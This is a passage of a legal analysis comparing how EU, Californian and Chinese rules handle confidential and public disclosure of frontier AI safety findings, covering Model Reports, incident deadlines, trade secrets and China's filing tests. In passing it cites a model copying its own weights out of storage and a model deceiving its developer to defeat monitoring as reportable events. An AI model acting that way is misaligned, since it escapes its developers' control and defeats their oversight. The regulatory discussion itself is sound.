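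The Office's copy of a Model Report must be complete, except that signatories may redact it where "national security laws to which Signatories are subject" require it. The exception also covers non-European laws, so an American developer could remove classified results from a test it ran with a US agency, and a Chinese developer could remove a state secret. Unless such a law requires redaction, a developer must hand over the material even if it thinks disclosure to the Office would be unwise for national security reasons. It may not redact material to protect trade secrets.

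The Code doesn't require signatories to explain national-security redactions. That is odd, because California makes developers justify redactions even to the public, as far as the underlying concern allows. The AI Office could presumably ask what kind of material is missing, but a developer might be legally unable to answer.

Signatories give the Office "(unredacted) access" to the Framework, with no such exception for national security. This will seldom matter, since a Framework describes methods and thresholds rather than results.

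### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
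| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", which the Code doesn't define.

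The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory updates the report at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of resolution, adds a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

The five-day deadline applies to a theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, which is an important gap in the American laws. It is less clear whether the Act itself requires a report of such a theft. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and doesn't list cybersecurity breaches separately. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft without further harm is not yet a serious incident.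 A signatory would find that difficult to argue, because it has accepted a deadline written for such thefts.

The American laws go further on deception. In California, a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can trigger an incident report before it does any harm. Under the Code, the same event would normally be a near miss, defined as a situation where a serious incident could have occurred but didn't. Near misses have no separate deadline, but they can require an update to the Model Report. Patterns of near misses connected to a later incident belong in the final report on that incident.

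Under the Act's preamble, developers should report serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, so a laboratory accident before release can also qualify (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 115*).

Signatories may redact incident reports only to comply with other EU law, such as data protection rules. The exception for foreign national security laws covers Model Reports, not incident reports. So if a non-EU government ordered a developer to keep an intrusion into its systems secret, the Code would give the developer no ground for removing it from its report to the AI Office.

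Separate rules cover incidents with high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some software used in hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a draft guide to those rules, explicitly excludes the reports that Article 55 requires from model developers, such as a report that a frontier model was stolen.

### The public summary

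Measure 10.2 is the only part of the chapter that requires signatories to publish findings. They must publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safeguards.

A developer could argue that publication is almost never "necessary", because the company already knows its own results, the AI Office has the full report, and the two can manage the risk without telling anyone else. On this reading, a signatory would publish only when outsiders had to act, for example when hospitals needed to prepare for a new kind of attack.

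The opposite reading is that outside scrutiny nearly always helps, because independent researchers can find mistakes in an assessment and companies that build on the model can add their own safeguards. Under the Code, readers are to interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which favours this reading. The exemption in the same measure also supports it. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer model", and there would be little reason to exempt these models if publication were already rare. The drafters seem to have expected a summary for most new frontier models. This seems the better reading, but the developer makes the first decision and doesn't have to explain it to the public.

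To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to show, roughly, that the model poses no more systemic risk than a reference model whose risks the developer already has good reason to consider acceptable. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new flagship with much stronger abilities in biology probably would not. The AI Office still receives a Model Report for an exempt model, with a justification for the exemption. The exemption for Frameworks is narrower and applies only if all of the signatory's models are similarly safe or safer.

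A signatory that publishes may remove material to avoid undermining its safety or security measures, or to protect "sensitive commercial information". The first ground would cover instructions for bypassing a safeguard, and probably the difficult step in the weapons example. The second is broader than California's ground for trade secrets. A disappointing test result might be commercially sensitive because customers would dislike it, even if it is not a trade secret. Removing results on this basis alone would conflict with the requirement to describe them at a high level, and that requirement should take precedence, since otherwise the summary would serve little purpose.

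Signatories don't have to mark what they remove, and Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for publication. California is stricter on both points. But the AI Office can compare a published summary with the full Model Report, while California's regulators normally see only the public version of a transparency report. The AI Office can therefore notice much more easily when a developer has left out a test with alarming results.

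A developer that serves both markets can use one document for both if it describes the safeguards as well as the results. The developer would have to follow California's timing and its narrower grounds for redaction.

### What changes for a developer that hasn't signed?

The Act still requires a developer that refuses to sign the Code to evaluate its model, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation. But the developer has not committed to sending a Model Report at release, following the incident deadlines or publishing a summary of its results. EU law places no general duty on non-signatories to publish safety findings about their models.

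Signing still has advantages for developers. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, while non-signatories must do so by other adequate means. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about them. A non-signatory could therefore end up giving the AI Office much of what a Model Report contains, but later and on request.

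The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

The Code's opening section states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Breaking a commitment in the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act either. If a signatory failed to publish a summary under Measure 10.2, the Commission would have to show that it had also breached Article 55, for instance because the public needed the information to manage the risk. This publication duty is much weaker than California's, which a large developer breaches simply by failing to publish.

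### Whom does Article 78 bind?

Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, covers material sent to the AI Office under the Code. If that rule also bound developers, a company might be unable to publish in California what it had reported to the AI Office.

The rule applies to the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (organisations that certify products) and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". They must respect the confidentiality of information "obtained in carrying out their tasks and activities". In particular, they must protect trade secrets, confidential business information, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information.

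There is a serious argument that this covers developers. A developer is a legal person, and the Act's rules on models are hard to apply without one, since it runs the evaluations, writes the reports and answers the Commission's questions. The phrase "tasks and activities" is broad enough to include this work. The preamble, quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page, refers just as broadly to "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation". The article also protects some interests that don't belong to the developer, so the developer can't waive them. For example, a pathogen recipe produced by a model would harm public security equally whether the developer published it or an official leaked it.

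The argument against is stronger, mainly because of the word "obtained". The Commission obtains a test result when a developer sends it, but the developer produced that result and would have had it even without the AI Act. The "other" persons also follow a list of public authorities and certification bodies, so the natural reading is that they do similar work, such as experts who advise the AI Office or contractors who test models for it. Recital 167 also supports this reading, giving the purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation of competent authorities".

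Applying the rule to developers' own findings would also conflict with other provisions. Signatories may give the AI Office a Model Report "through a publicly accessible link", which would be strange if sending the report made its contents secret. Measure 10.2 also calls for them to publish summaries of the same report. And trade secret protection exists to benefit the owner, who can normally choose to disclose the secret.

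Article 78 therefore almost certainly can't stop a developer from publishing its own findings. The developer can include the weapons test result in a Model Report in Brussels and a system card in California on the same day. Article 78 also doesn't stop it from publishing more than any law requires, although laws on weapons or classified information might.

The answer is less certain for information that a developer receives from the regulator. Suppose the AI Office tests a model, finds a weakness the developer missed and sends the developer the results. The developer has obtained this information through the Act's procedures, so the wording of Article 78 fits its situation better. If the results concern only its own model, it still has a good case for publishing them, since most of the protected interests are its own. If the Office included a contractor's test questions or a warning about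 a competitor's model, the developer should assume that it can't publish them. Even if Article 78 didn't apply, trade secret law or the terms on which the Office shared the material might prevent publication.

Article 78 clearly binds outside experts whom the Commission appoints to test a model. But the Code assumes that evaluators hired by the developer control the publication of their own findings. Their contract is more likely than Article 78 to stop them from publishing.

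### Start date and the 2026 amendments

Article 78 took effect on 2 August 2025. Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, lists it by name among the provisions that apply from that date, both in the original version (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*) and in the amended version (Holistic AI's page of the same title). The reference page *Article 78* also cites Article 113 but gives 2 August 2026, probably because it uses the Act's general start date and omits the exception.

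The confidentiality rule in Article 78 and the duties for general-purpose models both began to apply on 2 August 2025. The mistake matters because the later date would mean that developers spent a year sending Model Reports to an office the rule didn't yet bind. The Commission's powers to demand documents from model developers and test their models (Chapter IX), and to fine the developers (Article 101), have applied only since 2 August 2026.

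The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments passed in July 2026, changed almost none of these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) doesn't amend Articles 52, 53, 55 or 78, and it keeps the 2025 start date for Article 78. Its main delays concern high-risk AI systems, so they give developers no reason to stop preparing Model Reports.

One Omnibus amendment affects the Code by removing the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment. According to the amendment's preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, which means the Commission doesn't have to assume that a signatory complies with the Act.

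The Omnibus also gives the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When the Office finds that such a system breaks the rules, or when it makes a company's commitments binding, it must publish the main content of its decision and the names of the parties, taking into account their legitimate interest in confidentiality. A finding about a chatbot could therefore become public, but this duty doesn't cover decisions about the underlying model.

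### Exceptions to confidentiality

Article 78 requires the people it binds to keep information confidential "in accordance with Union or national law", so other laws can require or permit disclosure.

The first exception is that Article 78 doesn't protect trade secrets in cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. If an official leaked evidence that a developer had falsified its weapons tests, and the leak met the directive's conditions, the developer could not rely on the trade-secret part of Article 78. The exception is narrow, because the official might still have breached other parts of the article or the ordinary duties of EU staff.

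Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If a Model Report showed that a widely used model could guide attacks on a particular kind of water plant, the AI Office could use any power it has to warn national governments without breaching Article 78. The paragraph doesn't limit warnings to governments, but it doesn't create a new power to warn the public, so the Office would need to find one elsewhere. Paragraph 4 also preserves any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law, and paragraph 5 allows some sharing with regulators outside the EU.

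The other two paragraphs restrict what authorities may collect and keep. Paragraph 2 requires them to request only data that are strictly necessary, protect the data against cyberattacks and delete them when they are no longer needed. Although this paragraph refers to the risks of AI "systems", Articles 53 and 55 extend Article 78's confidentiality duties to information about models. Paragraph 3 concerns high-risk systems used by police, border and asylum authorities, and will rarely matter for a Model Report.

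The deletion rule could permanently remove some findings from public records. A historian in 2045 researching what the AI Office knew about a model in 2026 might find that the Office had deleted the report. The Code requires developers to keep the underlying documentation for only ten years after the model goes on the market.

### Can a member of the public request a Model Report?

The AI Act contains no blanket exemption from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, whereas California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Any EU citizen or resident, and any company with a registered office in the EU, can ask the Commission for a document without giving a reason. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it must handle requests for Model Reports under this law.

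The request must concern a document that the Commission holds, including one that it received from someone else. A Model Report may not qualify, because the Code refers to giving the Office "access" to it, for example through a secure channel. If officials only read the report on a system that the developer controls and never keep a copy, the developer could argue that the Commission doesn't hold it. The argument is weaker if the Office can download the report at any time, and it doesn't apply to notes or assessments that officials write themselves.

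If the Commission does hold the report, it normally consults the developer and then decides which exceptions apply. Three are especially relevant:

- Public security. If disclosure would harm it, the Commission must refuse, whatever the benefits of disclosure.
- Commercial interests, including intellectual property. The Commission must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.
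- The purpose of inspections, investigations and audits. The same balancing test applies.

The Commission must also release any parts of the document that the exceptions don't cover. In a Model Report on the weapons test, transcripts of the model's answers would fall under the public security exception and the six-month plans under the commercial interests exception. Withholding the model's name, the report's date or a sentence already on the developer's website would be harder to justify. Disputes would mainly be over material in between, such as a table of scores that embarrasses the company but doesn't help attackers.

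The Commission could refuse a request for a Model Report without examining it line by line if the EU courts accepted a general presumption of confidentiality for such reports. They have accepted one for documents in merger, cartel and state aid cases. A Model Report is much like a merger file, because in both cases a company gives a regulator strategic information it needs, and a specific confidentiality rule protects that information. Article 78 would be the developer's best argument for a presumption.

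The requester's best comparison would be with medicines. In 2020, in a case brought by PTC Therapeutics, the EU's highest court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release most of a clinical study report. The court held that the agency didn't have to presume such reports confidential, and that a company must explain specifically how disclosure would harm it. Like a clinical study report, a Model Report contains safety tests on a product that the public is already using. The requester could add that a presumption of confidentiality makes most sense while an investigation is open, and that a Model Report is a routine document that every signatory submits.

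The courts don't appear to have ruled on Model Reports, so either comparison could prevail. My guess would be that a court would let the Commission withhold most of a recent report, with or without a presumption, because so much of it is commercially or militarily useful. <br>

The age of the report could also matter. The exceptions apply only for as long as the contents justify protection, and a three-year-old evaluation of a retired model is worth much less to a rival than a report on a flagship model released last month. A requester would therefore have a better chance of obtaining the older report.

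Showing an overriding public interest is difficult. The courts expect more than a general appeal to transparency, so a researcher who argued only that AI safety is important would probably lose. Someone who could show that a hospital was relying on a model with a known, uncorrected fault would have a better case.

The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request for access, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases. A requester who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The developer can also go to court to stop the Commission from releasing its report. When incident reports are sent to national authorities, each country applies its own access law to the copies it holds. If the Commission refuses to release a report, someone could therefore still request a copy from a Swedish or Irish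 authority that holds one.

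## What do China's filing rules require, and what becomes public?

China's filing rules give officials a lot of information about a model, and the public sees almost none of it. In that respect a Chinese filing is more like an EU Model Report than a Californian transparency report. But a filing mostly covers whether a service produces prohibited, discriminatory or unreliable content, while a Model Report covers whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

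### Which services must file?

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), archived in English translation by AGORA, set out the basic rules. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including services offered through a programming interface. They don't apply to research, or to AI that a company or university uses without offering it to the public. The Measures would therefore not require a Chinese laboratory to tell anyone if it found an alarming ability in a model that only its staff used, whereas California requires confidential reports on internal use.

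Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only from providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the Measures don't define. A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies, since it can discuss politics with millions of people, while a tool that turns engineering drawings into lists of parts probably doesn't.

This test does not depend on how dangerous the model is in the sense used in California's law. A small model that writes social media posts may need a filing even when a far more capable model that designs proteins for drug companies does not.

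The Measures also apply to services offered from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can tell other bodies to take "technical measures" against it, which probably means blocking access. An American developer that stays out of the Chinese market therefore risks being blocked there, but it doesn't have to give the CAC any test results.

### Filing a model and registering an application

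A company that offers its own model to the public has to file it, while one that only calls a filed model can use the lighter registration. The difference matters for findings because registration doesn't require a safety assessment report, according to 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the industry and information technology bureau of the city of Guangzhou. (Chinese has one word for "safety" and "security", so translations switch between them.)

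For example, a company might build a homework helper on a filed model and give it a new personality and new instructions. These changes could make the model easier to manipulate, but officials receive a full assessment report only for the underlying model.

The two procedures also end at different levels of government. Under a CAC announcement of March 2026, local offices handle registration themselves, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The Guangzhou guide instead describes a single route for both procedures, through the province to the national regulator. The announcement is the better authority because the guide is undated and comes from a city bureau.

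### Which standard applies?

The Measures require an assessment without listing any tests. Those come from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, which has published two versions.

The committee released TC260-003 in February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The successor to TC260-003, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Compliance guides that cite only TC260-003 are out of date, although most of their numbers are still right.

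The new standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, confirms. However, according to its introduction, one of its purposes is to support the filing and registration system, so a company that ignored it would presumably have trouble getting a filing number. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter provisions are, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

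### The tests

Both versions use the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health
- five commercial violations, including infringing intellectual property and disclosing trade secrets
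- seven violations of other people's rights, including defamation, breaches of privacy and endangering someone's physical or mental health
- two kinds of poor answer, inaccurate and unhelpful, in services with higher safety needs such as medical information

The company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which must cover all 31 risks and every language and type of output the service offers. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. The company should update the bank every month. It checks the model's answers to random samples of these questions.

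It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each for testing refusals, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss anything sensitive.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
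| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of it |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
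| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

These figures are from the 2025 standard. The pass marks are the same as in TC260-003, but now only the 90% mark for the model's answers is in the main text. The other pass marks in the table, along with the sample sizes and question banks, are in an appendix marked "for reference". A company could probably use another method if it convinced officials that the method was as good.

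Under the 90% pass mark, every failure counts equally. A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass, and working instructions for a nerve agent would count as one failure, as would an insult about someone's home province. A company could therefore, in principle, find a very serious problem during the assessment and still record a pass.

TC260-003 also explains how to write the report. For each requirement, the company records whether the service meets it, doesn't meet it or isn't covered by it, and attaches evidence. It then gives an overall conclusion, which may be that the service only partly meets the requirements. If the company does its own assessment, the legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of its legal part all sign. The 2025 standard has no equivalent rules on signatures or overall conclusions,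 though the CAC may still impose them through its filing forms.

TC260-003 required a provider that built its service on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one. The new standard also omits this rule, though the Measures still require foundation models to have lawful sources.

### From the province to Beijing

The Guangzhou guide sets out the procedure for a filing:

1. The company contacts the provincial internet regulator and gets the filing form.
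2. It assesses its own service, writes the documents and prepares test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service.
4. If the office is satisfied, it sends the filing to the CAC. If not, it gives feedback, and the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
5. The CAC reviews the documents and the technology a second time. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

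A "filing" in China is closer to an application for approval than the word suggests. California's SB 53, by contrast, doesn't require developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

Besides the form and the assessment report, the company submits a description of how its algorithm works, information about the training data, its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords, its test questions, its privacy policy and its service agreement. Under the standard, the keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. Publishing it would tell users which words to avoid to get around the filter, so there is a practical as well as a commercial reason to keep it secret.

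Officials also receive test accounts both with and without the company's additional moderation. The accounts without it let them see how the underlying model behaves. They could ask it about pathogens, for example, and might learn something that isn't in the company's report. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable access under SB 53. In the EU, the Commission can test a model itself, but it doesn't do so automatically before release.

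After filing, the company should repeat its own assessment whenever it makes an important update to the model. The standard doesn't require the company to send the new results to anyone, but the Measures provide for modifying filings, so companies will probably report some updates to officials.

### What the CAC publishes

The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the procedure. The first list, from 2 April 2024, included each model's name, filing entity, territory and number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). These entries identify services but don't show how they performed. The Measures don't require the CAC to publish assessment reports, pass rates, test questions or officials' own test results.

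DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are both on the list, according to China Daily. If 8% of one chatbot's sampled answers contained prohibited content and 1% of another's did, both would pass and their entries would look the same.

The lists are even less informative about failures. A service that fails gets no number and doesn't appear, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a service whose provider hasn't applied or one that officials are still reviewing.

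The lists show how fast the market is growing. The CAC had counted 748 filed services by the end of 2025, 446 of which completed the procedure that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). On 14 September 2026, the CAC published another 124 services for July and August, seven of them on mobile devices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

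### What users can see

A provider must show its model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product details page. This lets users check a chatbot against the CAC's list. Article 10 of the Measures also requires the provider to disclose who the service is for and which situations and purposes it suits.

Under the 2025 standard, providers should also tell users the limitations of the service, summarize the models and algorithms it uses, and state what personal information it collects and why. This information should appear on the website, in the service agreement or in another place that is easy to find. For services offered through an API, it goes in the documentation. Naming the foundation model is optional.

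"Limitations" is the closest of these disclosures to a safety finding. A provider could meet the requirement by warning that the chatbot makes mistakes about medicine and doesn't know recent news, without disclosing dangerous capabilities, which are not limits on what the service can do. The Chinese disclosures are therefore most similar to California's basic transparency report.

### What must officials keep secret?

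Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections. They must explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms when officials ask, and provide technical help. The bodies and people who take part in assessments and inspections must keep confidential any state secrets, commercial secrets, private matters and personal information "that they learn of in performing their duties".

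Article 19's wording is close to that of Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, and the same argument about scope applies. A company doesn't learn its own test results by performing official duties, so Article 19 shouldn't stop it from publishing them. Other Chinese laws, such as those on state secrets, might stop it. Article 19 would more naturally cover an outside assessor, which TC260-003 allows a company to hire instead of assessing itself.

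Article 19 covers only four kinds of information in a filing. A company would have a good claim that its question bank and training methods are commercial secrets. Its claim would be weaker for a bare pass rate, because a competitor could learn little from a number like 93%. But information that officials don't have to keep secret doesn't automatically become public, and the Measures give outsiders no right to request it.

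Regulators can also disclose a provider's failing as a penalty. When a provider breaks the Measures and no other law sets the punishment, officials can issue a warning, "circulate criticism" or order corrections. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. Such criticism could reveal a specific problem to other companies or the public, at the regulator's discretion.

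### The older algorithm registry

China has separate registries for algorithms and generative AI services. The algorithm registry came first, under rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, these rules cover personalised feeds, rankings, search filters, dispatch systems and algorithms that generate content. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", which includes AI-generated text, voices and images, extended the filing duty.

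A public chatbot can need both an algorithm filing and a model filing. The provider submits the algorithm filing, which is the lighter one, within ten working days after starting the service. It consists mainly of a letter of commitment, an account of how the company manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text the provider proposes to publish.

That last document is why the registry reveals more than the CAC's list of generative AI services. The published text covers the algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, where the company uses it and what it is for. Services and suppliers that file under the deep synthesis rules must also link to this information from their websites or apps. A chatbot's entry might explain that a neural network turns a user's prompt into text, a filter then checks the text, and the purpose is to help with office work.

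The company writes the public description itself. The rules don't list its self-assessment, a separate document, among the items to be published. A rival or a researcher could learn from the description roughly how a product works, but not what went wrong in testing.

Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024) notes that technical supporters, which supply deep synthesis technology to other companies' services, must also file. The seventh list, from August 2024, added 487 algorithms to the registry.

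### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

TC260-003 does mention the dangers that California's law addresses. Under its general provisions, providers should pay close attention to the long-term risks of AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the risk that people use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

But those words are in Chapter 4, and the required assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete it without testing for weapons or self-replication. The 2025 standard omits the passage. Its cybersecurity provisions cover protecting the service from attackers, for instance by monitoring malicious inputs and checking the model for backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour), but don't address whether the model could carry out an attack itself.

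The list of 31 risks arguably covers weapons indirectly. Instructions for a nerve agent might count as promotion of terrorism, as content that other laws prohibit, or as a danger to someone's health. A careful company would probably include some questions asking for such instructions, which the model should refuse.

Even so, a list of questions only tests whether the model gives a forbidden answer. Finding out whether weeks of help from the model would get a biology graduate through a step they couldn't otherwise complete takes a much longer test, often with human participants. A model might refuse all the obvious questions and still provide that help through a series of innocent-looking ones.

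In September 2025, TC260 and China's national computer emergency response team published a second version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses cyberattacks, weapons knowledge and the loss of human control. The framework is guidance and doesn't add tests to the filing procedure. CSET (2025) interprets the generative AI standards as reflecting leaders' concern about content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. The question banks fit this interpretation well, although the standards also cover issues that concern regulators elsewhere, such as privacy and copyright.

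This is what a filing would normally contain for some typical findings:

| Finding | Would it normally be in a filing? |
| --- | --- |
| The model can guide a biology graduate through a difficult step in making a weapon | No |
| The model gives weapon instructions in answer to a direct question | Only if the company included such a question |
| The model can break into computer networks without help | No |
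| The model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring | No |
| 8% of the model's sampled answers contain prohibited content | Yes |
| The model refuses too many questions about Chinese history | Yes |
| The model has a hidden backdoor | Possibly, in the supporting records |

In California, a large developer would have to publish a summary of the first, third and fourth findings if they came from assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework. The summary would not need to cover the findings about prohibited content and Chinese history. So a developer could complete a Chinese filing truthfully and in full without including anything that California requires it to summarise. Chinese officials would then learn of those findings only if the developer volunteered them or the officials discovered them with their test accounts.

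### Reports after launch

Once a service is running, Article 14 of the Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop it, correct the model (for example, through further training) and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers users doing something illegal with the service must act against them, keep records and report that too. The article sets no deadline in days for either report.

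Article 14's reporting duty goes further than California's in one respect. If a user in Shanghai asked a chatbot for help with an illegal biological weapon and the provider noticed, the provider would have to report the user even if the attempt failed. In California, this generally wouldn't count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. But the Chinese report concerns particular content or a particular user. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to explain what else the model can do, and it doesn't make the report public.

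The public sees mostly totals on enforcement. In July 2026 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Under CAC measures in force since 1 November 2025, network operators, including AI developers that run online services, must also report cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity. They must usually report within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. A sufficiently serious theft of a model's weights could therefore require a report in China much sooner than the five days the EU's Code of Practice allows. The measures cover harm to networks, systems and data, not a model's abilities, so they would not require a developer to report a worrying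 test result.

Separate measures for AI services that imitate human interaction took effect in July 2026. Merits & Tree report that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, called the same month for faster work on a general AI law. That law would be the most obvious place for a duty to report frontier risks.

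## If one jurisdiction makes a finding public, can it stay confidential elsewhere?

Once a developer puts a finding on a public website, nobody can keep it confidential in practice, whatever the rules in their own country. For example, a Chinese filing would normally leave out the result of the biological weapons test, but officials in Beijing can read it in the transparency report that the developer published for California, as can officials in Brussels, journalists and rivals. The scores, questions and methods behind a one-paragraph summary can still stay secret for years.

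In 1978 the US Congress opened pesticide makers' health and safety data to qualified members of the public. But it barred the Environmental Protection Agency from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies unless the company that had submitted the data agreed, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984). Such a restriction can work when readers have to apply to a government office. California's SB 53 instead makes developers publish "clearly and conspicuously" on their own websites, according to the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer could try to block foreign visitors, but any reader in California could copy the page and send it abroad.

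### What publication does to a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information only if it meets three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the person who lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A test result no longer meets the first condition once a developer publishes it. The definition has no exception for publication required by foreign law, so a result published only because California required it also loses protection in Germany.

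US federal law protects information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily work it out by proper means. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law similarly protects information that the public doesn't know, that has commercial value and that its owner has taken steps to protect. Publishing the information on an open website defeats a trade secret claim under either law.

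*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* is the leading American case on what a company loses when safety data become public. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the EPA disclose much of that material. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, which the government can't take without compensation. But it also held that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use disclosed data to improve its products or register them abroad, because the value of a trade secret lies in having exclusive access to it.

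A footnote in the judgment matters even more for dangerous-capability findings. The Court wrote that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the loss is not a taking of a trade secret, because it comes from customers valuing the product less and not from competitors catching up. The same reasoning applies to a developer that loses customers after they read that its model can help with a weapon. The footnote concerns compensation under the US Constitution and doesn't define trade secrets for SB 53 or EU law, but it supports the view that a bad result is seldom a trade secret for that reason alone.

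Details that the developer hasn't published can remain protected. Under the directive, information can be secret "as a body" or in the precise way its parts fit together, even if each part is public. For example, a developer might combine five published techniques to draw out a model's full abilities. The choice, order and settings of those techniques could still be a trade secret after the developer has announced the result.

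Competitors can also learn about a released model without reading any report. The directive allows people to acquire information by testing a publicly available product, and US law permits reverse engineering, though a developer's terms of service may forbid some tests. A released model's behaviour is therefore hard to keep secret for long, while the method the developer used to discover it is easier to protect.

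### What must a regulator still keep secret?

If the AI Office holds a developer's 150-page Model Report and the developer has published a two-page summary of it, do officials still have to keep the contents of the summary confidential?

The published sentences are no longer trade secrets that Article 78 can protect. Under EU case law, they also fall outside professional secrecy, the general duty of EU staff to protect confidential information. In a 2006 case about Bank Austria, an EU court held that this duty covers information only if it is known to a limited number of people, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interests at stake deserve protection. Sentences on a company's website fail the first test because anyone can read them.

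The other 148 pages remain protected, and officials could easily reveal some of their contents by accident. If the summary refers to "meaningful assistance" and an official tells a journalist that this meant 33 percentage points, the official has disclosed a score. Even confirming that the summary is accurate reveals that nothing in the full report contradicts it. An official who wants to discuss the finding is safest quoting the developer's page.

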